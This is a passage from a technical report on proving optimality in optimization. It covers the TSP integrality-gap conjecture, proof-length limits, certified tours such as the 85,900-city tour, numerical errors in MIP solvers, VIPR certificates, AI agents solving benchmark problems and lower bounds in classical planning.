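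No one has found a metric example with a ratio above 4/3, and the four-thirds conjecture is that none exists. If it is true, the guarantee drops to 33%. Michel Goemans stated the conjecture in a 1995 article, and *A Proof of the Boyd-Carr Conjecture* (2011) describes some of the article's evidence for it. Goemans showed that adding any class of valid inequalities then known could raise the subtour bound by a factor of at most 4/3. A larger increase would have refuted the conjecture.

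It was still open in November 2026, according to Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*. They proved a limit of 89/64, or about 1.391, for graphic instances, in which the distance between two cities is the number of roads on the shortest route, as in the two-triangle example. The previous limit, 7/5, had stood for more than a decade.

Cook, Hougardy and Petrich (2026), in *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP*, confirmed the conjecture for up to 14 cities by computer. The solutions of the subtour relaxation form a polytope with finitely many corners, and for any table of distances at least one corner is an optimal relaxed solution. For each corner, another linear program finds the metric distances that make the shortest tour as long as possible relative to the relaxed solution.

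| Cities | Corners, ignoring city names | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 10/9 ≈ 1.111 |
| 8 | 13 | 8/7 ≈ 1.143 |
| 10 | 462 | 20/17 ≈ 1.176 |
| 12 | 68,342 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| 14 | 17,672,908 | 17/14 ≈ 1.214 |

A proof of this kind is valid only if the list of corners is complete. Cook and colleagues found that the published lists had missed 1 corner for 11 cities and 22 for 12 cities, though none of these was a counterexample. They repeated their own enumeration with other software for up to 13 cities. The other software was too slow for 14 cities, so that list depends on one program.

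In *The Integrality Gap of the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Villa, Vercesi and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture for instances with any number of cities n, provided the optimal relaxed solution uses at most n + 8 links. This extends their 2025 result for n + 6. There are infinitely many such solutions because a chain of links with weight 1 can have any length. Shortening every chain to a single link leaves a finite list, and they proved that a limit computed for a shortened solution also holds for all the longer versions.

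A corner that is not a tour has at least n + 3 links, and every corner with exactly n + 3 consists of two triangles and three paths. Villa and colleagues suspect that the worst ratio for every number of cities occurs at a corner of this shape. Computations up to 14 cities are consistent with this, and proving it would settle the whole conjecture. But other corners can have as many as 2n − 3 links, so the n + 8 theorem covers a smaller share of the range as n grows.

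Other researchers have focused on half-integral solutions, in which every weight is 0, ½ or 1. Schalekamp, Williamson and van Zuylen conjectured that these include the worst cases. Jin and colleagues proved the 4/3 limit for a class of half-integral instances that contains the two-triangle family. For half-integral instances in general, the best ratio their 2026 paper reports is 1.49776.

### Looser relaxations: one-way routes and schedules

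The guarantee is weaker if distances depend on direction, as they do with one-way streets. Sosso and colleagues describe a family of such instances in which the ratio of the optimal route's length to the lower bound tends to 2, even though a detour is never shorter than the direct trip. An optimal route can then have a certified gap of almost 100%.

Scheduling relaxations can be looser still. Suppose two 4-hour jobs, A and B, share one machine, and the aim is to finish both as early as possible. A common model gives the jobs starting times s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub>, and uses a variable y that is 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does. The finishing time T must be at least s<sub>A</sub> + 4 and at least s<sub>B</sub> + 4. Two more constraints keep the jobs from overlapping:

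s<sub>B</sub> ≥ s<sub>A</sub> + 4 − M(1 − y)

s<sub>A</sub> ≥ s<sub>B</sub> + 4 − My

M is a large constant that disables the constraint for the order not chosen. If A goes first, y is 1 and the first constraint makes B wait for A to finish. The second would make A wait for B, but subtracting M removes its effect. M must be at least 8 because A starts at 0 and B finishes at 8.

The relaxation allows y = ½, which loosens each constraint by M/2. Since M/2 is at least 4 hours, both jobs can start at time 0. This gives a lower bound of 4 hours, but the optimum is 8.

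With n jobs of this kind and an order variable for each pair, every job can still start at time 0 in the relaxation. The bound stays at 4 hours while the optimum rises to 4n hours, so the model's integrality gap grows without limit. Splitting into cases by the order variables raises the bound slowly. A pair whose order is undecided doesn't restrict the starting times, so the bound in each case is 4 hours times the longest chain of jobs in a decided order. The bound reaches 4n hours only when the order of all the jobs is decided, so the proof needs at least one case for each ordering, which is 3,628,800 cases for ten jobs.

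A single cut proves the same result by requiring T to be at least the total amount of work. This cut is obvious when there is one machine and the jobs are always available. In a factory with several machines and jobs that become available at different times, total work is often a poor bound and better cuts are harder to find.

A time-indexed model has a variable for each job and each hour at which it could start, and lets at most one job run in any hour. For the two 4-hour jobs, the relaxation can give each job a weight of ½ on starting at hour 0 and ½ on starting at hour 4. Each job then finishes at hour 6 on average, so the bound is 6 instead of 4. The same model can prove the full 8 hours by testing a deadline of 7 hours. A 4-hour job that meets this deadline must be running during the fourth hour. Two such jobs would need a total weight of 2 in that hour, but the limit is 1, so even the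 relaxation has no solution.

The tighter bound requires a much larger model. For 100 jobs on one machine, the model with the constant M has 4,950 order variables. A time-indexed model covering 30 days in one-minute steps has about 4.3 million variables, and halving the step would double that number.

### Why some optimality proofs must be long

Cuts and branching can raise a loose bound until it reaches the optimum, but the proof may become very long. If the question is whether a tour of length at most L exists and the answer is yes, such a tour is a short proof that anyone can check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs, where "short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs.

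To prove that a tour is optimal, one must show that the answer to "Is there a tour of length at most L?" is "no" for every L smaller than the tour's length. This question is NP-complete, so a fast procedure can translate any question in NP into it. If every "no" answer about tours had a short proof, so would every "no" answer to any question in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they differ, some tours have no short proof of optimality in any format. A language model might find short proofs that existing solvers miss, but not for those tours.

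This obstacle remains even if a small gap is allowed. Gupta and colleagues cite a proof that approximating the shortest metric tour to within a factor of 123/122 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. By the same reasoning, some instances have no short proof of a bound within about 0.8% of the optimum unless NP = coNP. Wolsey's theorem guarantees a short proof of a bound within 50% for every metric instance, because a dual solution of the subtour relaxation needs only a modest number of multipliers. The exact limit between 0.8% and 50% is unknown.

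For some methods of proof, exponential lower bounds on length hold whether or not NP equals coNP. One such method is cutting planes, which combines the given constraints into new inequalities and rounds them where the variables are whole numbers. For example, if x and y are whole numbers, 2x + 2y ≥ 3 gives x + y ≥ 1.5, and therefore x + y ≥ 2. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1997 that some conclusions need exponentially long cutting-plane proofs even though a person can easily see that they are true. Pudlák's constraints describe a network that contains k points all linked to one another, and a colouring of that network that uses only k − 1 colours and gives linked points different colours. No such network exists, because the k points need k colours. Pudlák proved that a short cutting-plane proof of this would yield a small circuit of a restricted type that distinguishes networks with k mutually linked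 points from networks that can be coloured with k − 1 colours, and that no small circuit of that type can do so.

Branching has similar limits. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021) considered proofs that may split on any whole-number combination of the variables, not just on whether a tour uses one link. They constructed a traveling salesman instance for which every such proof has exponentially many cases. For another example, they showed that the exponential size persists after random noise changes the coefficients, so the difficulty does not depend on exact numbers. Noah Fleming and colleagues (2021) proved exponential lower bounds on proof size for a form of branch and cut, which combines splitting with cutting planes, provided the coefficients stay reasonably small.

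Another approach would be to write one linear program whose optimum is the shortest tour for every table of distances. Adding variables can sometimes replace a huge list of inequalities with a short one, but Samuel Fiorini and colleagues proved in 2012 that this is impossible for tours. Thomas Rothvoß strengthened the result in 2014 by proving that any linear program that describes the tours exactly needs a number of inequalities that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

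Rothvoß proved the same for perfect matchings, which pair up all the points of a network, even though a fast algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total distance. So the size of an exact linear program does not determine how hard each instance is. The program has to work for all distances at once, whereas a certificate has to work for only one table of distances, which is why 25 relations beyond the degree equations were enough in 1954.

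### The difficulty of finding cuts

Even if a short proof exists, a solver still has to find it. Separation is the task of finding an inequality of a given type that the current relaxed solution violates, or showing that none exists. For loop conditions, separation takes polynomial time, so a computer can find the subtour bound without listing trillions of inequalities. For comb inequalities, nobody knew of a fast method or a proof that none exists, though Manfred Padberg and Martin Grötschel conjectured in 1985 that a fast method exists.

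In October 2026, Finet and Drouin-Touchette proved in *Separating comb inequalities is NP-hard* that the conjecture is false unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved quickly. They started from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that every clause holds. They showed how to turn a formula with v variables and m clauses into a relaxed solution on 40v + 70m + 30 cities. This solution satisfies every loop condition, and it violates a comb inequality exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. They used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to propose constructions and candidate arguments, which they examined themselves.

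A fast comb finder would therefore solve 3-SAT. The weights in the constructed solutions are all 0, ½ or 1, and any comb that such a solution violates falls short by exactly one crossing. A fast method that found only the large violations, or estimated the largest one to within less than half a crossing, would thus solve 3-SAT too. None of these methods exists unless P = NP. Finding the best bound that all the comb inequalities give together is also NP-hard.

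Once a solver has found a comb, it is easy to check that the handle and teeth meet the definition, which allows any odd number of teeth, three or more. The difficulty lies in searching for the proof. If a solver stops because it has found no violated comb, one may still exist.

Fast methods exist for some restricted cases, including combs whose teeth each contain two cities and combs with any fixed number of teeth. Finet and Drouin-Touchette also leave open whether the problem stays hard when the relaxed solution is a corner of the subtour relaxation, the kind of solution a solver usually has to cut off.

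### Worst cases and ordinary problems

A worst-case theorem needs only one bad example of each size, so it doesn't show how often such examples occur. *A Proof of the Boyd-Carr Conjecture* reports that the subtour bound is usually within a percent or two of the shortest tour in practice, far closer than the 50% that theory guarantees. *Integrality gap preserving reductions* (2026) cites experiments in which randomly generated instances had a low ratio with high probability. These results come from particular collections of problems, so a user with an unusual set of routes can rely only on the 50% guarantee.

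A proof of optimality can be long even when the gap is small. *Separating subadditive Euclidean functionals* (2015) studies branch-and-bound proofs for cities placed at random in the plane, with the subtour bound used in each case. When the number of cities n is large enough, such a proof almost certainly needs at least e raised to the power cn/(log n)<sup>6</sup> cases, for some positive constant c, however the solver chooses which links to include or exclude. *Comb inequalities for typical Euclidean TSP instances* (2020) extends this result to bounds that also use every comb inequality up to a fixed size.

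"Large enough" may be far beyond any problem that people want to solve. If c were 1, the exponent would stay below 1 until there were about 24 million cities. The theorem therefore does not rule out short proofs at a few thousand cities, and it does not cover solvers that use larger combs or other kinds of cuts.

Search methods that may miss a violated comb can still be useful. Finet and Drouin-Touchette cite an experiment with Concorde, an exact traveling salesman solver, on 15 instances with 1,000 to 2,500 cities. Switching off two of its routines for finding combs more than doubled the total running time.

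## Computed proofs for very large problems

Researchers have used Concorde to apply the 1954 method to tours with tens of thousands of stops. The best-documented case has 85,900 "cities", which are points from a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*.

### The 85,900-city certificate

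LKH, a heuristic program by Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, was the first to find a tour of 142,382,641 units. Concorde then took more than 136 CPU-years (years of work for a single processor) to prove that no tour is shorter. Few people could repeat such a long computation, so Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, published a certificate and a program to check it. The certificate is a 32.2 MB file containing the tour, 18,312 inequalities, a tree of cases and a dual solution for each final case. The checker has 6,646 lines of code and does not solve any linear programs. It works in five steps:

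1. Add up the length of the tour.
2. Confirm that every tour satisfies each of the 18,312 inequalities.
3. Compute a lower bound for the whole problem from the stored multipliers. This bound is 142,381,678.19, about 963 units below the tour's length, so the certified gap is already less than 0.0007%.
4. Use reduced costs to discard links that no shorter tour can contain, as Dantzig and colleagues did by hand. This leaves 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links.
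5. Follow the tree of cases. Each split takes a set of cities and separates the tours that cross its border exactly twice from those that cross it at least four times. In every final case, confirm that the bound is above 142,382,640.

All the distances are whole numbers, so a tour longer than 142,382,640 units is at least 142,382,641 units long, and the LKH tour is optimal.

The check took about 569 hours on one processor, roughly 1/2,000 of the solving time. One part of step 2 took up almost all of those hours.

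| Phase of the check | Time |
|---|---|
| Matching inequalities to known types | 1.8 seconds |
| Validating 826 inequalities of no known type | 568.5 hours |
| Computing the bound and discarding links | 24 minutes |
| Bounding the final cases | 70 seconds |

For 17,135 of the inequalities, the checker only had to confirm that they fit the definition of a known type, because a general theorem proves each type valid. These include 2,027 loop conditions and 5,216 combs. The other 1,177 inequalities came from a Concorde routine that can produce valid cuts outside all the known types, so each needed its own proof.

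Each of these inequalities gives a minimum, β, for the total number of times any tour crosses the borders of certain sets of cities. The number of crossings depends only on which sets each city belongs to, so the checker can keep one city from each group that belongs to exactly the same sets and drop the rest. Applegate and colleagues illustrate this with a comb on 27 cities that shrinks to 8. The checker then defines the length of a link between two cities as the number of borders it crosses and finds the shortest tour of the remaining cities. If that tour makes at least β crossings, so does every tour of all 85,900 cities, because skipping cities never adds a crossing.

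These small problems can still be hard. The longest one solved took 39.6 hours. Five others would have taken more than 100 hours each, so the certificate includes proofs for them. Another 346 had the same pattern as inequalities elsewhere in the list, which left 826 to solve. Applegate and colleagues could have shortened the check by storing more proofs, but the file would have been much larger. Without the unclassified cuts, the whole check would take less than half an hour.

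### Repairing approximate multipliers

Concorde relies on commercial linear-programming software, which rounds its multipliers, so they may violate the conditions for a valid bound. But any multipliers can be turned into a valid bound if every variable has a finite upper limit.

Take the linear program from the start of the report, which minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, and suppose that each variable xⱼ lies between 0 and a limit uⱼ. Replace any negative multiplier in y with zero, and let r = c − Aᵀy be the list of reduced costs. For every feasible x,

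c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ b·y + r·x.

If rⱼ is positive or zero, the term rⱼxⱼ is at least zero. If rⱼ is negative, the term is at least rⱼuⱼ. The cost of every feasible solution is therefore at least

b·y − (the sum of |rⱼ|uⱼ over all negative rⱼ).

A tour uses each link at most once, so every uⱼ is 1 and the deduction is the total size of the negative reduced costs. Dantzig and colleagues made the same deduction when they subtracted E from the length of their tour.

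In their five-city example, the correct potentials of 3, 2, 3, 5 and 5, with a multiplier of −4 on the cut, proved a bound of 32. Suppose software returns 3.01 for city 1. The formula then gives 2 × 18.01 − 4 = 32.02, which is too high because a tour of length 32 exists. The error makes the reduced costs of the four links at city 1 as low as −0.01, so the repair subtracts up to 0.04 and gives a valid bound of 31.98. If all the distances are whole numbers, this bound still proves every tour has length at least 32.

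The repair must not introduce rounding errors. Applegate and colleagues store each multiplier with 32 binary digits before the point and 32 after it. A computer can add and subtract such numbers exactly, as long as it checks that no result is too large to store. The linear-programming software then affects only how good the bound is, so even nonsense output would give a valid bound, though probably a useless one.

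A solver can therefore also stop before the exact optimum. In April 2023, researchers computed a lower bound for a tour of 136,606,128 stars from a linear program with about 1.8 billion variables and 241 million constraints. According to the University of Waterloo's *136,606,128 Stars*, Google's PDLP software solved this program only approximately, and the team then used exact arithmetic to derive the bound from the approximate dual solution.

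### Tours of Japan and South Korea

Later proofs cover tours measured in travel time between real addresses. In late 2024, a team at Waterloo and Roskilde proved that a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores, lasting 35,578,434 seconds, was the shortest possible. LKH had found a tour of this length within 16 hours of receiving the data, but the proof took another two months and about 43 CPU-years.

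The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* describes how a single split can raise the bound. One relaxation had a bound of 35,574,287 seconds, leaving a gap of 4,147 seconds. In its solution, the edges crossing the border of one set of shops had a total weight of 2.8. A real tour crosses any border an even number of times, so the team considered two cases. With at most two crossings, the bound rose to 35,577,076 after further cuts, and with at least four it rose to 35,576,908. The lower figure became the new bound, which reduced the gap to 1,526 seconds.

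Closing the rest of the gap was much harder. The first four searches ended with gaps of 106 to 404 seconds. Each search can produce cuts that improve the original relaxation, so the team restarted from a better bound each time. The fifth search, with 113,651 subproblems, completed the proof.

In March 2025 the team finished a proof for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. It lasts 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, and the University of Waterloo's *korea81998* describes it as the largest road-map problem solved to optimality. Helsgaun found a tour of this length the day after receiving the data. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares the proof with four earlier ones:

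| Stops | Year solved | Subproblems | Total CPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

For the Korean tour, the team spent longer looking for cuts and tested 16 possible splits before choosing each one. The search needed far fewer subproblems than any of the others, even though this was the largest problem. The team could not tell whether the new strategy was responsible or they were "just lucky", because they could not run enough trials to compare strategies.

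Concorde can solve a problem with a few thousand stops on its default settings, but the proofs for the largest tours were not automatic. The team switched between cutting and branching during the run and tried new routines, guided by the gap between the bound and the LKH tour. As a check, they started the final search with a limit one second above the best known length, so that it had to find an optimal tour again. This tests the run but, unlike the 85,900-city certificate, doesn't give outsiders a file to check.

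### Small gaps that nobody has closed

For larger problems, researchers have very good tours and bounds but no proof of optimality. The best known tour of 1,904,711 populated places around the world is 7,515,755,912 metres long. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025 by cutting 44 metres from an earlier tour of Helsgaun's. The lower bound in the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* dates from June 2007. The other problems in this table are tours of stars in three dimensions, measured in parsecs.

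| Problem | Best tour | Lower bound | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 stars | 979,419.1 | 979,414.9 | 0.0004% |
| 1,904,711 places on Earth | 7,515,755,912 | 7,512,218,268 | 0.047% |
| 2,079,471 stars | 28,884,352.4 | 28,884,139.0 | 0.0007% |
| 136,606,128 stars | 1,417,520,624.8 | 1,417,289,796.6 | 0.016% |
| 1,331,906,450 stars | 4,961,937,077 | 4,943,597,110 | 0.37% |

A delivery firm could treat these tours as optimal for nearly any practical purpose. Even the last gap guarantees that a tour of 1.33 billion stars is within 0.4% of the shortest. The researchers think the tour is much better than that, and the University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* calls the lower bound "the culprit". A loose lower bound probably also explains most of the world tour's remaining gap of 3,538 km, because heuristics have shortened that tour by only 192 km since November 2008.

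Closing even a tiny gap can be difficult. For the 250,000 stars, cuts alone left a gap of 5.1 parsecs, and branching reduced it only to 4.2 (University of Waterloo, *250,000 Stars*). *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, November 2026) constructs sets of points in the plane on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially even though the integrality gaps are tiny.

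The number of stops is also a poor guide to difficulty. The team that worked on the 250,000 stars solved a tour of 109,399 stars in 127.7 CPU-days, whereas the 49,687 UK pubs took 250 CPU-years. The University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* therefore qualifies its claim that the star tour is the largest solved instance. A planner's user cannot estimate a proof's computing time from the problem's size alone.

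### Wrong answers from general solvers

Concorde handles only the traveling salesman problem. For most scheduling problems, people use general mixed-integer solvers, nearly all of which use rounded arithmetic and allow small constraint violations. The 2017 edition of MIPLIB, a public library of test problems, labels 193 instances as numerically troublesome, partly because different solvers gave different answers.

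Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, examined how often rounding causes a solver to make wrong decisions. They ran a simplified version of the open-source solver SCIP, without cuts, and used exact methods to recheck every decision to close a case. Every decision was correct on 55 of 57 easy problems. Of 50 problems chosen for their numerical difficulty, half had at least one wrong decision. Even in this harder set, only about 5 in every 100,000 closed cases were closed wrongly, but one such error can be enough to make the final answer wrong.

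| Problem | SCIP's answer | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| ns1866531 | 0 | 10 |
| bernd2 | 11,209 | 113,091 |
| aim-200 | no solution exists | 200 |
| dano3_4 | 576.4352247221 | 576.4352247072 |

These errors would affect users differently. On bernd2, SCIP accepted a solution that slightly violated the constraints and had an objective value a tenth of the true optimum. A user who took 11,209 as the lower bound would calculate a gap of 909% for an optimal plan. On aim-200, SCIP wrongly reported that no solution exists, which a user could disprove with any feasible plan from a learned planner. A bound that is slightly too high, as on dano3_4, is more dangerous because it could make a suboptimal plan look optimal. The error on dano3_4 was only about 0.00000001, but users can't tell from the solver's output how large such an error is.

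Programming mistakes can have the same effect. SCIP 9.1 has more than a million lines of code, over 150 times as many as the checker for the 85,900-city tour. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes a tool that shrinks a problem while the solver still gets it wrong, so that developers can find the fault. The tool contributed to 24 of the 51 documented fixes for mixed-integer problems across several SCIP releases.

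One of these faults had been on the developers' list for more than three years. It was in a presolver, a routine that simplifies the problem before the main search. The presolver needed the largest value that four terms of a constraint could take together:

25.6 × 3,000 + 44.8 × 2,000 + 38.4 × 800 + 44.8 × 2,600 = 313,600

It used 153,600 instead and derived false conclusions from that figure, which led SCIP to return an incorrect solution. The tool reduced the problem to five variables and three constraints, so this sum can be checked by hand.

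### Certificates for any mixed-integer program

VIPR is a certificate format for mixed-integer programs in general. A VIPR file states the problem in exact numbers, gives a solution and the claimed bounds, and then derives the lower bound line by line. Each line can use only three kinds of argument:

- Multiply earlier inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up, as in weak duality.
- Round the limit of an inequality whose variables and coefficients are all whole numbers.
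- Assume each side of a split in turn, derive the same inequality from both, and then drop the assumptions.

The last rule combines the cases of a branch-and-bound proof, such as the one for the three-job example.

SCIP 10, released in November 2025, can solve mixed-integer linear programs exactly and write a VIPR certificate. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), it still does much of the work in fast, rounded arithmetic. It solves most relaxations approximately and repairs the multipliers to get a valid bound. If the repair fails, for example because a variable has no upper limit, SCIP solves the linear program again in exact arithmetic. In Hoen and Gleixner's tests on easy problems, SCIP needed this slower step for about 3% of the closed cases overall, but for 30% in problems with unlimited variables. Giving every variable a sensible limit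 therefore reduces the computation needed to certify a schedule.

With a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 MIPLIB test cases, compared with 342 for the default mode. Hojny and colleagues estimate that the exact mode is about ten times slower. Exact arithmetic accounts for a factor of three or four, and the rest is because the exact mode doesn't yet support some features, including all but one family of cuts. Writing and checking the certificate adds time, but no more than the solving itself takes.

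The certificate also leaves out presolving. SCIP checks its final solution against the original problem, but the certificate proves the lower bound only for the simplified one. If a presolver wrongly removed the best schedules, a VIPR checker would accept a bound that is too high for the original problem. The three-year-old fault was in this part of the program. Separate certificates for presolving exist only for problems with integer data in which every variable is 0 or 1. For other problems, a user who wants a complete proof has to turn presolving off, which usually makes solving slower.

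The checker can also contain mistakes. SCIP's developers provide an ordinary checker in C++, and another is available through CakeML, a framework for writing verified programs. The second checker's developers used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove it correct. Its users do not need to trust SCIP's million lines of code, but they still have to trust that the file states the right problem.

### Fourteen gigabytes for a small problem

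A certificate that records every step can be enormous. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) uses SCIP 10 to prove the case of Chvátal's conjecture for sets drawn from eight elements. The conjecture states that if a collection of sets contains every subset of each of its members, then its largest group of mutually overlapping sets is no larger than its largest group of sets that all share one element. Eight elements give 256 sets and 2<sup>256</sup> possible collections of them.

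Earlier researchers had solved this case in 5.2 days without writing a certificate. They estimated that the file would exceed 1 TB, too large for the checker. Looney and colleagues divided the problem into 38 parts, counting as one any cases that differ only in the names of the elements. The 38 certificates total 14 GB, and the checker accepted them all in 1,970 seconds of processor time. Recording the proof increased the computing time from about 5 hours to 11.5.

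These files are more than 400 times as large as the 85,900-city certificate, although checking them took about a thousandth of the time. The traveling salesman certificate is compact because it can rely on theorems about combs and because the checker proves the unfamiliar cuts again. VIPR proofs can't rely on such theorems, so SCIP has to write out the reasoning. A firm that certifies schedules every few minutes would have to store such files and keep up with checking them.

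The division into 38 parts has no certificate of its own. Looney and colleagues proved on paper that their method of dividing the problem is sound, and they used a short program to confirm that the parts cover every case. They leave a machine-checkable version of this step to future work.

### Routing and benchmark problems

Decades of research on the traveling salesman problem produced the families of cuts used in the largest proofs. Other planning problems lack proofs at much smaller sizes. In delivery problems with time windows, a vehicle must reach each customer within a set period. On November 25, 2026, CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) listed better solutions for five such problems with only 167 to 876 locations, so no valid bound could have certified the previous records as optimal.

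AI agents have begun to solve some of the open cases. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave single agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra unsolved benchmark problems and told them to design a specialised algorithm for each. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) lists the first five, all from MIPLIB. The agents proved optimality for three of them in 11, 20 and 34 minutes. One of the three was a packing problem for which Gurobi had found the same solution in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 threads, but no one had proved it optimal. Another was a vehicle-routing problem with 393,800 variables. In 150 minutes of work on the remaining two, the agents found a better solution and bound for one and made no progress on the other.

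Rybin adds that Anthropic had reported similar results two weeks earlier with 300 agents. The Astra agents combined tree searches and custom proofs with open-source linear-programming software, choosing a different mixture for each problem. To check such a proof without trusting the agent, a user would need the whole argument in a format such as VIPR, including the steps that the agent did in rounded arithmetic.

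## Proving that a sequence of actions is cheapest

The proofs for tours and mixed-integer programs start from linear constraints already written for the problem. An action planner starts from a list of possible actions and their effects, and returns a sequence of actions. A lower bound on the cost of every other sequence has to be derived from the same list.

Classical planning, the standard form of the problem, describes the world by facts that are either true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has a cost and preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can run. Its add effects are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects are the facts it makes false. A task consists of the actions, an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions that can run in order from the initial state and ends with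 every goal fact true. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. Every action has one certain outcome, so the model excludes chance events such as a truck breaking down.

For example, suppose a truck at town A must visit towns B and C and return to A. The only roads are A–B and A–C, and each drive costs 1. Five facts describe the task: "at A", "at B", "at C", "visited B" and "visited C". Driving from A to B requires "at A", adds "at B" and "visited B", and deletes "at A". The other three drives work the same way. The plan A–B–A–C–A costs 4, and no plan is cheaper.

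This is much harder to prove in larger tasks, because n facts allow up to 2<sup>n</sup> states. Deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is PSPACE-complete, as Helmert and Schindler (2026) note in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. A tour is always short enough to write down, but even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. For example, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.

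### Heuristics as lower bounds

In action planning, a heuristic is a function that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from a state. It is admissible if its estimate never exceeds the lowest cost of reaching the goal from that state. An admissible heuristic's value at the initial state is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every plan. Planners obtain such heuristics by relaxing the task.

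One relaxation ignores delete effects, so once a fact is true, it stays true. After driving to B, the truck is at both A and B, and it can drive from A to C without going back. It is also still at A, as the goal requires. The cheapest relaxed plan has two drives, which gives a bound of 2. Finding such a plan is NP-hard in general, so some planners use a weaker heuristic, h<sup>max</sup>, which also treats the cost of achieving several facts as the cost of the most expensive one. Visiting B and visiting C each cost 1, so h<sup>max</sup> gives a bound of 1.

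To build a pattern database, the planner keeps some of the facts and drops the rest, solves this smaller task from every possible state, and stores the resulting costs in a table. If the planner keeps the truck's location and "visited B", the truck must drive to B and back, which gives a bound of 2. Keeping "visited C" instead also gives 2. Adding two such bounds can count the same action twice, but the planner can avoid this by dividing each action's cost between the tables, a method called cost partitioning. If the A–B drives cost 1 in the first table and 0 in the second, and the A–C drives cost 0 in the first and 1 in the second, each table still gives 2 and the sum of 4 is a valid bound.

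A linear program can reach the same bound by counting how often a plan uses each action. Let x<sub>AB</sub> be the number of drives from A to B, and so on. Every plan must satisfy these constraints:

- x<sub>AB</sub> ≥ 1 and x<sub>AC</sub> ≥ 1, because the truck must visit both towns.
- x<sub>BA</sub> − x<sub>AB</sub> = 0 and x<sub>CA</sub> − x<sub>AC</sub> = 0, because the truck must leave B and C as often as it arrives.

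Doubling the two visit constraints and adding the two equations gives x<sub>AB</sub> + x<sub>BA</sub> + x<sub>AC</sub> + x<sub>CA</sub> ≥ 4. This is weak duality again, with multipliers 2, 2, 1 and 1, and this lower bound proves the plan optimal.

The counts ignore the order of the actions, which can make the bound loose. Suppose the truck must also visit a town D, whose only road leads to B. The cheapest plan is now A–B–D–B–A–C–A, which costs 6. But one drive from B to D and one back satisfy every constraint on those two towns, even though the truck never gets from A to B. With the two drives to and from C, the bound is still 4. Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson had the same problem with separate loops, and a cut solves it here too. The truck must drive from A to B at least once in every plan, and adding this constraint raises the bound to 6. Planning researchers call a set of actions a landmark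 if every plan must include at least one of them.

### Searching when the first bound is too low

In most tasks, the value of the heuristic h at the initial state is below the cost of the best plan. Optimal planners then usually raise the bound with A* search. For each state it has found, A* records g, the cost of the cheapest known path to that state. It repeatedly expands the state with the smallest g + h, which means generating every state that one action can reach from it. When the next state to expand is a goal state, A* stops and returns the path to it.

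Suppose A* stops when it selects a goal state from its queue, and the path to that state costs B. Every state still in the queue then has g + h ≥ B, where g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the estimated cost of getting from there to a goal. If h is admissible, meaning it never overestimates, no plan through those states can cost less than B. A* therefore works like branch and bound, with the queued states as the cases it has yet to split.

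This argument assumes that the software is correct. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) reports that organisers of planning competitions had been checking claims of optimality by computing optimal costs in advance with specialised solvers or by proving bounds on paper.

### A certificate made of states and costs

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, designed a certificate that a separate program can check. It concerns pairs (s, c), meaning that some sequence of actions has reached state s at a total cost of c. To prove that every plan costs at least B, the certificate gives a property φ of such pairs and proves three lemmas:

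1. Initial lemma: φ holds for the initial state at cost 0.
2. Inductive lemma: if φ holds for a pair and an action leads to a new pair with a cost below B, φ holds for the new pair too.
3. Goal lemma: φ does not hold for any goal state at a cost below B.

Suppose a plan costs less than B. Since no action has a negative cost, the running total stays below B throughout. By the initial lemma, φ holds at the start, and by the inductive lemma, each action preserves it, so φ holds in the last state. That state satisfies the goal at a cost below B, which contradicts the goal lemma, so no plan costs less than B.

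For the original truck task, with B = 4, a single inequality can serve as φ:

c + 2u + m ≥ 4

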